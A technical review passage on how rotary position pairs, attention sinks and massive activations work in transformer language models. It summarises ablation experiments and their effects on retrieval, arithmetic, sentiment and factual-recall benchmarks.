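Pair 12 in Jonasson's Phi-1 head also determines the head's attention sinks. Only two of more than 800 keys have a positive term in this pair: the end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first line break, at position 204. Both receive a large share of the attention. In this pair, their keys are short and point roughly toward the average query, while ordinary keys are long and point away from it. The Gemma 7B head has the same arrangement. In its slow pair, the first token's key has length 2.8 and lies 43 degrees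 from the query, while an ordinary key has length 11.7 and lies 127 degrees away.

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, found a similar geometry in whole query and key vectors, mainly in Llama-3-8B, with checks in Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. Keys form one tight cluster and queries another, and the two point in partly opposite directions, so the average dot product is negative. The first token's key is unusually short, which keeps its dot product with any query close to zero and therefore above the typical negative score. A single key can thus attract attention from almost every query without being closely aligned with any of them. An ordinary token scores higher than the first token when its key fits the query well enough.

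*What are you sinking?* (2025) describes sink keys as short and well aligned with the queries. The Gemma 7B numbers fit both descriptions, since the first token's term is positive but accounts for less than a quarter of the gap.

A sink token often carries massive activations in the residual stream, but its key is short, so it can have unusually small entries in the key dimensions where other tokens have massive values. The massive activations keep its key nearly constant but do not make it large. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* describes a few tokens with unusually small key entries that fit this pattern.

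In Llama-2-7B, the connection between sinks and slow pairs is more direct. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, multiplied queries and sink keys entry by entry and ranked the products. On average, the top two dimensions supplied about 75% of the positive part of the score. In about 80% of heads, these two dimensions formed a single rotary pair, typically around pair 55 of 64. In layer 15, which they list head by head, the top two dimensions of every head belong to pairs 51 to 63, within the range of 46 to 63 that Jonasson's frequency bound allows for this model.

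Chen and colleagues argue that a sink needs both dimensions of a pair, because a signal in only one would fade as the pair rotates. This part of their explanation is weaker, because turning the query and key arrows of a pair by the same angle changes no score, so an arrow along one axis works just as well as a diagonal one. A long arrow will usually show up in both dimensions because most directions in the plane give both entries a substantial size. The sink's score stays stable because the pair rotates at a low frequency.

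Papers also disagree about whether the first token's position matters. *What are you sinking?* argues that RoPE favours the first token because it leaves that token's key unrotated. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested this by giving the key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink did not weaken substantially in any of five models. This result counts against a special role for the unrotated key, but it would also be expected if slow pairs produce the sink. In the Gemma 7B pair, for instance, the first token's term stays between 20 and 34 at every distance within the context, so changing the rotation has little effect. The experiment therefore does not show how much the slow pairs contribute.

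Rotation does matter once a text exceeds the training length. In Llama-3-8B, Wertheimer and colleagues found that the sink's share of attention stayed within a stable range up to the training length of 8,000 tokens, then fell sharply towards zero. When they calculated attention without the rotation, the share stayed roughly constant. The Gemma 7B pair suggests how this can happen. Its term for the first token turns negative at a distance of about 11,300 tokens, and its term for ordinary keys turns positive at about 12,100. Beyond that point, the pair raises the attention scores of distant ordinary tokens and lowers the sink's.

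### Meaning, distance or a default

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what the large values in slow pairs do. Jin and colleagues hold that they carry the meaning of the text, and Barbero and colleagues also suspect that slow pairs carry semantic information. According to Jonasson, the large values mainly form an offset that suppresses distant tokens. The sink studies suggest that they act as a switch that sends attention to a default token when no other token is relevant to a head.

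The two papers that discuss meaning use the term differently, so they agree less than their wording suggests. Barbero and colleagues describe a "semantic channel" in the apostrophe head that distinguishes the first token from all others. This channel is semantic in that it depends on the kind of token and hardly on distance, but it doesn't encode what the text is about. Jin and colleagues use meaning to refer to the content of the prompt, such as the opinion in a film review. The apostrophe head supports the sink account at least as well as it supports theirs.

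A pair carries content in this stronger sense only if its term differs between ordinary tokens, and in the apostrophe head it hardly does. But long arrows can amplify small differences. With a query arrow of length 12 and √d of 16, shifting a key by 1.33 in the query's direction raises the score by 1 and multiplies the weight by 2.7. A large pair could therefore distinguish tokens even if their keys look almost identical on a map of massive values. However, if the query arrow is the same at every token, the pair ranks the keys in the same order for every query, apart from the effect of distance. It can then mark some tokens as generally worth attending to, but the query has to vary too for the pair to match a particular question to its answer.

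There is evidence that slow pairs as a group help heads choose between distant tokens. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses them as a compact summary for selecting tokens in retrieval heads, which copy needed information from earlier in the context. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed each pair's term at distances beyond one full turn of that pair. This raised the scores of four of five models on HELMET, a suite of long-context tasks. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, rose from 35.7 to 40.0. At a distance of 32,000 tokens, only the 24 slowest of Qwen3-8B's 64 pairs still contribute under this rule, so any information the model needs to select tokens that far back must be in those pairs. The experiment does not show whether that information is in the few pairs with massive values or in the slow pairs with smaller values.

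The same experiment is also relevant to the offset account. Du and colleagues show that a Qwen3-8B head that mainly attends to the previous token also attends to tokens at certain longer distances, where the fast pairs realign. Cutting off the fast pairs after one full rotation removes these extra attention peaks. The peaks are the kind of false match that pair 12 suppresses in Jonasson's Phi-1 head. The improvement in Qwen3-8B suggests that the model's own offsets suppress them only partly.

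The offset and sink accounts are compatible, and the Gemma 7B pair fits both. Its ordinary query and key start 4.06 radians apart, just above the 3.98 that Jonasson's angle bound requires, so it is a rotary offset feature. At a distance of 4,500 tokens, its penalty cuts an ordinary token's weight to about 1/32 of that of a token at distance 0. The same pair gives the first token its thousandfold advantage, because that token's short key exempts it from the penalty, which grows with distance for ordinary tokens.

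A pair could also carry both content and an offset, with the content as a small variation on top of a large constant penalty. The accounts conflict only over which part of the large values a task needs. If the large values carry content, overwriting them removes the signal that identifies a passkey or an opinion. If they provide an offset and a default, the signal may survive in other pairs, but distant false matches and unrelated tokens outweigh it. The model fails to retrieve the passkey in both cases, so this failure alone does not show which account is right, although it is the main evidence that Jin and colleagues give for the content account. A more direct test would take a head that retrieves the passkey and compare the large pair's contribution to the attention score for the passkey with its contribution for filler tokens at similar distances. A clear difference would show that the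 pair helps to identify the passkey, while equal contributions would mean that other pairs identify it.

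## Large activations in the residual stream and what depends on them

Massive activations keep the keys of attention sinks nearly constant. Researchers understand this role better than the role of massive values, partly because they have trained models that largely lack massive activations.

### From an early feed-forward block to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early feed-forward blocks usually write them into the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B this block is in layer 2, and in Qwen3-8B it is in layer 7.

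A feed-forward block in these models computes two lists of numbers from the normalised vector h, multiplies them entry by entry, and maps the products back to the width of the residual stream:

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h).

The function SiLU pushes large negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. For tokens that acquire massive activations, it changes almost nothing. Each product then multiplies one weighted sum of h's entries by another, so the output grows with the square of the input. In the channels that hold massive activations, a single direction s dominates the result:

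F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ · n · cos²α.

Here s has length 1, λₖ is a constant for channel k, n is the number of channels, and α is the angle between h and s. The second form holds because RMSNorm gives h a length of √n.

Suppose n is 4,096 and λₖ is 1. A vector unrelated to s typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with it, which gives an output of about 1, while a vector with a cosine of 0.7 gives about 2,000. Without the squaring, the second output would be only about 45 times the first.

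The affected channels share almost the same direction s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. Sun, Chen and colleagues list four massive activations for one text in Llama-2-7B, with sizes 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first is 1.69 times the second and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, as expected if each pair belongs to one token.

The first token almost always lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and over 98% acquired massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed in training. Full stops and line breaks can line up with s in the same way, because in early layers many heads make these tokens attend mainly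 to themselves.

Massive activations stay in the residual stream once written, since later blocks typically add entries 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. Normalisation then removes most of the differences between the tokens that carry them. For example, if one token has massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547, another has 802 and 477, and their other entries are negligible, RMSNorm turns both pairs into about 55 and 33. The key matrix therefore produces practically the same key for both tokens, because its input is practically the same. Heads whose queries match this key better than they match ordinary keys use the tokens as sinks.

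Near the end of the model, one or more blocks write entries of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second to last.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* calls the layer where massive activations first appear the Massive Emergence Layer. The paper places it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the normalisation before the feed-forward block also contributes to the massive activations, because its largest gains fall on channels where the first token already has large entries. The massive activations still appeared without this normalisation, but they were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large activations appeared in the middle layers but faded later.

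The word "single" is somewhat too strong, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 4 and 5. The location is also less certain for Llama 3. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's vector is already far longer than the others at layer 2 of the closely related Llama-3-8B.

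### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested Llama-2-13B by replacing its massive activations with zero or with their average. They measured perplexity as well as accuracy. The accuracy in the table is the mean over five benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and school science.

| Model and replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
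|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B, zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B, average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B, zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B, average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the benchmarks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. With the massive activations set to zero, both models do no better than guessing. A perplexity of 5,729 means the 13B model is about as uncertain about the next token as it would be with 5,729 equally likely options.

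The averages came from 100 other texts, so they could not contain any information about the prompt. The models therefore needed a constant, called a bias, like the b in y = Wx + b.

The life cycle explains why the average works so well. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, or about 5.5% of each average's magnitude. If their magnitudes rise and fall together, as their common direction s implies, RMSNorm cancels this variation and the attention block receives the same vector as before.

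Setting the massive activations to zero removes the constant, but it also restores the token's other entries to full size, because RMSNorm no longer divides them by a very large number. The first token then has key and value vectors that depend on its meaning. The collapse in the table could come from losing the constant, from the changed key and value vectors, or from both.

The constant reaches other tokens through attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens of Llama-2-7B add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position. Gu and colleagues emphasise instead that the first token's value vector in Llama-3-8B is much shorter than the others, so it adds little. In both cases, the output of a head that attends mostly to the sink hardly depends on the text.

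If a model's performance collapses when an activation is set to zero, the model depends on that activation's value, but the collapse doesn't show that the value carries information. The same limitation applies to experiments that overwrite massive values in queries and keys.

### Masking only part of the first token

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes a milder intervention called WeMask. It leaves the residual stream intact and changes only what the attention blocks receive for the first token. In each layer after the massive activations appear, it zeroes the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains. The table gives the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five question-answering benchmarks.

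| Share of channels masked | Masked only at test time | Masked during fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43% | 64.43% |
| 10% | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 30% | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 50% | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 70% | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 100% | 37.89% | 62.24% |

Partial masking raised the average score by at most half a point. This improvement may not extend to other model families, since masking at test time lowered all five scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

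The paper attributes the improvements to a less rigid first token, which lets attention adapt more to the text. Its attention maps show a weaker sink, but its control experiments suggest that the method works partly because it leaves the massive activations intact. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, masking the channels with the largest entries reduced accuracy from 86.69% to 29.10%, close to guessing. WeMask kept accuracy at 86.25% even when masking 70% of the channels. The 30% of channels with the smallest gains must therefore preserve what the attention blocks need from the first token.

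The last row of the table shows the effect of full masking. When the model first encountered it at test time, scores on four of the five benchmarks fell to about the level of guessing, while the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 61.75%. When fine-tuning had included full masking, the average score was only 2.2 points below that of the unmasked model. The trained model depended on the first token's contents, but fine-tuning could largely remove that dependence.

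The fine-tuned model may still have used an attention sink. Qwen3's key and value projections have no bias terms, so a fully masked first token has key and value vectors of zero. Its score with every query is 0, and it adds nothing to a head's output. Heads can still attend to it when the other tokens score well below 0, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to use this token as its new sink.

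### Models trained without massive activations or without sinks

Tests on a finished model cannot show whether another model could learn to work differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one aspect of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which a single token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

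| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

An extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the residual stream, so no block can write an entry in the thousands. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry no longer shrinks the others and has no special use. The model with DynamicTanh had almost no massive activations, yet it had more attention sinks than the standard model.

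In the last row, where the training loss left out predictions with fewer than about 1,000 preceding tokens, most sinks disappeared while the largest activation grew tenfold. So massive activations can exist without most of the usual sinks, just as sinks can exist without massive activations. The two usually occur together because standard normalisation makes massive activations a convenient way to produce a constant key.

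The quadratic amplifier is not essential either. A model with attention blocks in place of all its feed-forward blocks still reached activations of 637 and had a sink ratio of 73.9%. The activations built up gradually over many layers, and perplexity was somewhat worse, at 10.8.

Gating works because it gives heads another way to contribute almost nothing. A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still copy from somewhere, and copying from a sink with a short value vector adds little to its output. A gate multiplies the head's output by numbers computed from the current token, which can be close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no attention sinks in gated models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, and attributed this to gates that depend on the query and are mostly close to zero.

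The variants that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried support this explanation. A fixed gate, which could not respond to the text, left the sink ratio at 42.2%. A single gate shared by all heads left it at 31.2%, while a separate gate for each head reduced it to 6.4%. Heads evidently need to switch off individually and according to the text.

Changing the softmax has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid function, which does not require the attention weights to sum to one. A head could then give every token a small weight, and sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters. Earlier, Sun, Chen and colleagues kept the softmax in a small GPT-2 model but gave each head an extra learned key and value vector, which served as a built-in bias. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

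Adding gates to a model that has already been trained can lower its performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that Qwen3-4B scored 53.61% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.45% after fine-tuning that also introduced gates. For Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 60.09% to 52.66%. The rest of each model had developed with sinks in place, and fine-tuning may have been too short to reorganise it.

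Language models can therefore reach a normal perplexity without massive activations and, if they have gates, with hardly any sinks. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and many of them can be predicted from nearby text. The perplexities in the table could therefore be nearly unchanged even if the models had lost some of their ability to find a passkey thousands of tokens back.

### Separate scores for retrieval and other tasks

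Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, measured retrieval separately in hybrid models, such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, which use full attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. In these models, massive activations peak just before each full-attention layer. They shrink after each of these layers when the layers are rare, but stay large between them when they are frequent. Output gates on the full-attention layers make the activations much smaller but do not remove the pattern.

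Su and colleagues took six hybrid models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and set the first token's four largest entries to zero before every full-attention layer. The last column of the table gives the chance-corrected score, which is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains after this change. It is calculated here from the average accuracies, using a chance accuracy of 50% for PIQA, 25% for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, and zero for the other benchmarks.

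| Task | Before | After | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.1% | 66.8% | 83% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 65.6% | 56.4% | 77% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 51.1% | 45.7% | 79% |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 37.8% | 32.0% | 85% |
| SWDE (facts from web pages) | 35.6% | 16.1% | 45% |
| FDA (facts from regulatory documents) | 45.4% | 15.3% | 34% |
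| Hidden item in filler text, first version | 71.0% | 19.3% | 27% |
| Hidden item in filler text, third version | 36.9% | 4.3% | 12% |

Most retrieval tasks lost more than half their accuracy, while the multiple-choice tasks kept over three quarters. Jin and colleagues report a similar split for massive values, but here the intervention changed only four entries of one token before each full-attention layer. If these entries are constants, as in Llama-2, then retrieval can depend on values that carry no information about the prompt. Su and colleagues did not test this by replacing each entry with its usual large value. They did replace each entry with its channel's mean, but this also removed the peak, and retrieval fell again.

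In a control experiment, setting four random entries to zero had almost no effect. Accuracy still fell substantially when RMSNorm's original divisor was kept to prevent the token's other entries from growing, so in hybrids that growth is not the only cause of the loss.

Su and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, keeping the massive activations large between the full-attention layers. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%, with SQuAD improving from 37.8% to 42.2%. PIQA stayed at 70.1%. The method is not yet practical because it first needs a normal run on the same prompt to supply the values.

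The hybrid design may explain much of the split. The linear layers have a state of fixed size, which cannot store every detail of a long text, so exact retrieval depends heavily on the few full-attention layers. Damage at the inputs to those layers would affect retrieval first, while the linear layers could still support a choice between two everyday actions. In Llama-2, which has no linear layers, zeroing the massive activations reduced average accuracy on common-sense and science questions to the level of guessing. SQuAD doesn't fit a simple division between retrieval and other tasks, since its answers are in the prompt and the model lost only 15% of its accuracy on it. SQuAD passages are usually short, so the distance to the answer may matter as well.

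*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) compared near and distant retrieval in small GPT-2 and Llama models trained from scratch on lists of 64 items. Some models had to reproduce the whole list, and others only the last one to seven items. The researchers then disrupted every attention layer in which the first token received more than 80% of a head's attention. Recall of whole lists fell, most of all for the first item, while recall of the last items did not change significantly. Disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only around those positions.

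This is weaker evidence about sinks than it may seem. The intervention applied dropout to entire attention layers, so it also disrupted any other heads in those layers that retrieved list items. Each task also had its own trained model, and training a model to report only the last seven items does not reward distant retrieval.

The result also appears to conflict with the conclusion of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. In their models, heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens, and sinks become rare when training leaves out short contexts. The two findings are compatible if sinks reduce the output of short-range heads while other heads retrieve distant information. Without a sink, a short-range head would add unrelated information to the residual stream, and later layers would have to separate the retrieved information from it. Neither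 group tested this by removing the sink from the short-range heads alone and measuring distant retrieval.

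## Overwriting the large values: results for retrieval, reasoning, sentiment and factual recall

The evidence that some capabilities depend on massive values more than others comes mainly from one experiment. Jin and colleagues overwrote large query and key entries in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared accuracy on nine tasks with and without the change. Four of the tasks are contextual: finding a number in filler text, solving two sets of mathematical word problems, and judging whether a film review is positive. The other five test factual recall with questions that have two possible answers.

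### One overwritten entry per vector

During prefilling, Jin and colleagues find the largest entry of each token's query in each head. They replace it with the average of the whole query tensor, which is the array that holds the queries of all heads and all prompt tokens:

q[s, h, k*] ← mean(Q), with k* = argmaxₖ q[s, h, k].

Here s is the token, h the head and k the dimension. The same operation applies to the keys. The formula has no layer index, so it presumably applies in every layer. A head has 128 dimensions in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and 256 in Gemma2-9B, so the operation changes less than 1% of all query and key entries.

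The paper calls this the disruption of massive values, but the overwritten entries are not the ones that its five-times rule selects. That rule may select several dimensions in a head or none, whereas the procedure always overwrites one entry per vector. If a head has large entries at dimensions 50 and 114, only one of them is overwritten at each token. The largest ordinary entry is overwritten even in a head with no massive values. The formula also compares signed numbers, so taken literally it would leave an entry of −15 in place and overwrite a 3.

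Zeroing even one entry per vector can greatly change a head's attention. In the Gemma 7B head that detects apostrophes, the slow pair is about (−4.1, 11.3) in ordinary queries and (11.2, −3.5) in ordinary keys. If 11.3 and 11.2 are the largest entries in their vectors, replacing them with zero before rotation changes the pair's contribution for an ordinary key from −85.5 to 0. The first token's key is only (−2.5, 1.3) in this pair, so its largest entry is probably elsewhere, and the pair contributes (−4.1)(−2.5), or about 10. After division by 16, the first token's advantage from this pair falls from 6.9 to 0.6. Its weight falls from about 990 times an ordinary token's to 1.9 times, so the head loses most of its default preference for the first token.

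As a control, Jin and colleagues overwrote the smallest entries instead of the largest. The largest change among the 33 scores in the main comparison was an improvement of 2.7 points, from 94.7% to 97.4%, for Gemma2-9B on film reviews. In further runs with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, overwriting up to 20 small entries per vector also had little effect on word problems and reviews. This control is weak, though, if the smallest entries were already close to the average that replaced them.

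The table gives the accuracy of each model in percent, first intact and then with the largest entries overwritten.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey of 6 digits, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2.0 | 100 → 9.0 | 100 → 9.0 |
| Passkey of 12 digits, up to 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.0 |
| Passkey of 48 digits, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
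| GSM8K (word problems) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA (word problems with options) | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
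| Celebrity | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Every loss on a contextual task is larger than any loss on a factual task. The smallest contextual loss is 37.0 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on AQUA, and the largest factual loss is 29.5 points, for Llama3-8B on Art.

### Finding a passkey

A passkey prompt tells the model that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. It then repeats a few stock sentences about green grass and blue sky, and somewhere among them it twice gives a random number, such as 383816. The model has to return the number. Every intact model did so every time, at all three lengths.

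With the largest entries overwritten, the models almost always failed to retrieve the six-digit number. Their accuracy was 0–2% at all prompt lengths according to the paper's text, but its table shows 9% for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the shortest prompts. A random guess would be right once in a million attempts, so these two models could still sometimes retrieve the number.

Accuracy was even lower on the longer prompts, but the passkeys were also longer, so the added distance may not have made the task harder. A model that copies six digits correctly 9% of the time would copy twelve correctly 0.8% of the time if its success on each half were independent, which is close to the 1% that Qwen2.5-7B scored.

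The shortest prompts also help test the offset account, in which large values in slow pairs suppress distant tokens. In Llama-3 models, a pair at the average position of the band turns by about 0.00015 radians per token, or 0.019 radians over 128 tokens. If both its arrows have length 12, that rotation changes the score by at most 0.24 and a token's weight by at most 27%. And in the printed example, the number is in the last sentence of the prompt. Losing a penalty on distant tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on short prompts. Losing a default token, or content that the large values carry, could still explain them.

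Jin and colleagues classify passkey retrieval as contextual knowledge understanding, but they also say the model only has to locate the number, not understand the text. The result is therefore evidence about finding and copying, and evidence about understanding has to come from the other contextual tasks.

### Word problems and inequality puzzles

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps. One asks for the total number of arms on seven starfish with 5 arms each and one with 14. The answer, 49, depends on quantities that appear only in the prompt. Jin and colleagues used the first 1,000 problems of the training set and told the models to put the final answer at the end. With the large values overwritten, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B kept about a fifth of their original accuracy, and Llama3-8B kept about a twentieth.

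AQUA contains algebra problems with five answer options. In one, two friends start from opposite ends of a 43-kilometre trail, one walking 15% faster, and the model must work out how far the faster one has walked when they meet. The paper describes the losses on AQUA as more than 40 points, which is true for Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B but not for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models ended below the 20% expected from random guessing, so some of the failures were probably answers that did not settle on any option.

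Both collections test several abilities at once. A model has to read the quantities, choose the operations and carry them out over many decoding steps, using arithmetic it learned in training. A wrong final answer could come from a failure in any of these.

The inequality puzzles are simpler. Each gives two relations, such as A > B and B > C, and asks how A and C compare. The model chooses among three options, one of which is that the relation cannot be determined. The first version of the paper by Jin and colleagues reports these scores for four models:

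- Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77% to 3%.
- Llama3-8B fell from 61% to 9%.
- Mistral-7B fell from 59% to 12%.
- Llama-2-7B fell from 48% to 2.5%.

These puzzles are short and need no calculation or world knowledge, so the damage isn't limited to long prompts or long solutions. But every model scored far below the one-third that guessing would get right, so here too the models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

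### Film reviews

To test sentiment classification, Jin and colleagues told three models to answer "Negative" or "Positive" for each of 1,000 IMDB reviews. The intact models classified about 95% of the reviews correctly. Overwriting the largest entries reduced accuracy to between 1.8% and 11%, although the paper's text reports single-digit accuracy for all three models.

Guessing would give about 50% on this task. The sample outputs suggest that the models failed to give a sentiment judgment, though a model that misread every opinion could in principle also score near zero. In response to one prompt, Gemma2-9B encouraged the user about an imagined film project and asked what kind of film they had in mind. Llama3-8B once repeated its instructions in garbled form, describing itself as a critic who could help.

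Some outputs contain much of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B proposed a scene in which a character called Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival in Stockholm. All three names appear in one of the reviews printed in the paper, so the model kept information about the review but lost the request to judge it. Another output begins in the middle of a word, continues through a hostile review and ends with the instruction to judge the statement. It looks like a long copy of the prompt. If so, the model could still copy text during decoding from a key cache that the overwriting had damaged.

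These samples, which Jin and colleagues chose as illustrations, don't show how often each kind of failure occurred. But they suggest that the scores on film reviews measure the ability to follow an instruction as well as to recognise an opinion.

### Perplexity, variety and readability of the answers

Jin and colleagues also measured perplexity, apparently of the models' answers, since the paper prints a value beside each sample output.

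| Model | IMDB | AQUA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8.38 → 112.61 | 3.21 → 10.34 | 4.17 → 8.35 |
| Gemma2-9B | 14.39 → 48.06 | 4.83 → 13.93 | 6.09 → 16.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.45 → 14.71 | 2.95 → 9.53 | 1.98 → 8.62 |

Overwriting the large values raised perplexity in every case, most for Llama3-8B on film reviews, while overwriting the smallest entries changed it very little. But perplexity is a poor guide to whether an answer addresses the question. Gemma2-9B's encouraging reply about a film project has a perplexity of 9.1, lower than the intact model's average on reviews. Jin and colleagues point out that endlessly repeated text can have a perplexity as low as 2.99.

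They therefore added two measures. The first is the share of two-word sequences in the answers that are unique, a rough indicator of variety. It fell from 0.81 to 0.09 for Gemma2-9B on film reviews, and from 0.92 to 0.67 for Llama3-8B. But on GSM8K, Gemma2-9B's answers became slightly more varied, so the measure did not follow accuracy closely.

For the second measure, people and GPT-4 judged whether outputs were readable. The first version of the paper reports a readable share of 99–100% for the intact models and 2–8% with the largest entries overwritten. One output counted as unreadable is a fluent paragraph that calls the premise of a film disturbing and suggests another topic, so "readable" must have meant something like "sensible as an answer to this prompt".

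These results confirm that overwriting the large values severely damages answers to contextual prompts. They are not evidence that factual recall suffers less, because Jin and colleagues published perplexity and variety only for the three contextual tasks in the table.

### Factual questions

In the Cities task, the model judges whether each of 1,496 statements about the locations of cities is true or false, for example that Tokyo is in Japan or that Lodz is in the Dominican Republic. The model has to recall the answer from its weights because it isn't in the prompt. Accuracy fell by 11 to 23 points, to between 76% and 88%. The paper's text gives a narrower range for the drop, 15–20%.

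Jin and colleagues built the other four sets themselves. A language model wrote yes-or-no questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked them, and people inspected them and rejected 8–11%. Each final set has 200 questions. Typical questions are whether Babe Ruth was a famous football player, whether Pablo Picasso was a founder of Cubism, whether the first iPhone came out in 2007 and whether Taylor Swift was born in Los Angeles. At least one printed question is ambiguous: whether the ASCII character set is limited to 256 characters. The listed answer is "no", but ASCII has only 128 characters, so "yes" is defensible too.

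The losses on these four sets range from 9 to 29.5 points. The paper describes Celebrity as the most resilient category, but Technology lost fewer points in all three models. Gemma2-9B lost less than the other two models on all four sets but more than both on Cities, so the ranking of the models depends on the kind of fact. Guessing gets about half of the questions right, so the raw loss greatly understates the damage behind a score such as Llama3-8B's 64% on Art.

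Cities and IMDB both require one of two words as the answer, and in both tasks the first word of the answer comes directly from the disturbed prefilling phase. So neither the number of possible answers nor the phase that produces them can explain the difference between 76–88% and 2–11%. But the prompts differ in length as well as in the source of the answer, since a review can run to several hundred words and a statement about a city fits on one line.

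### Replacing the largest entries with other values

Besides the average, Jin and colleagues tried replacing the large values with zero or the minimum in Llama3-8B, and with zero, the minimum or the maximum in Gemma2-9B. The passkey columns give accuracy on the shortest prompts.

| Replacement | Llama3-8B: GSM8K | IMDB | Passkey | Gemma2-9B: GSM8K | IMDB | Passkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0% | 11.0% | 9% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 2% |
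| Zero | 1.6% | 13.4% | 8% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Minimum | 2.7% | 10.8% | 9% | 15.2% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Maximum | – | – | – | 14.7% | 1.9% | 2% |

The choice of replacement value hardly mattered. The average and zero should give similar results, because positive and negative entries largely cancel when averaged over the whole tensor, which leaves an average close to zero. For example, if a head has values of 15 in two dimensions and entries of magnitude 1 with random signs in the other 126, its average is about 0.2.

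The results for the minimum and maximum are more surprising. The paper doesn't define these values, but if they are taken over the whole tensor, as the average is, replacing the largest entry with the minimum makes it a large negative number, and replacing it with the maximum makes it even larger. The damage to Gemma2-9B was almost the same whether the largest entries disappeared, changed sign or grew, so the model apparently depends on these entries staying close to their normal values.

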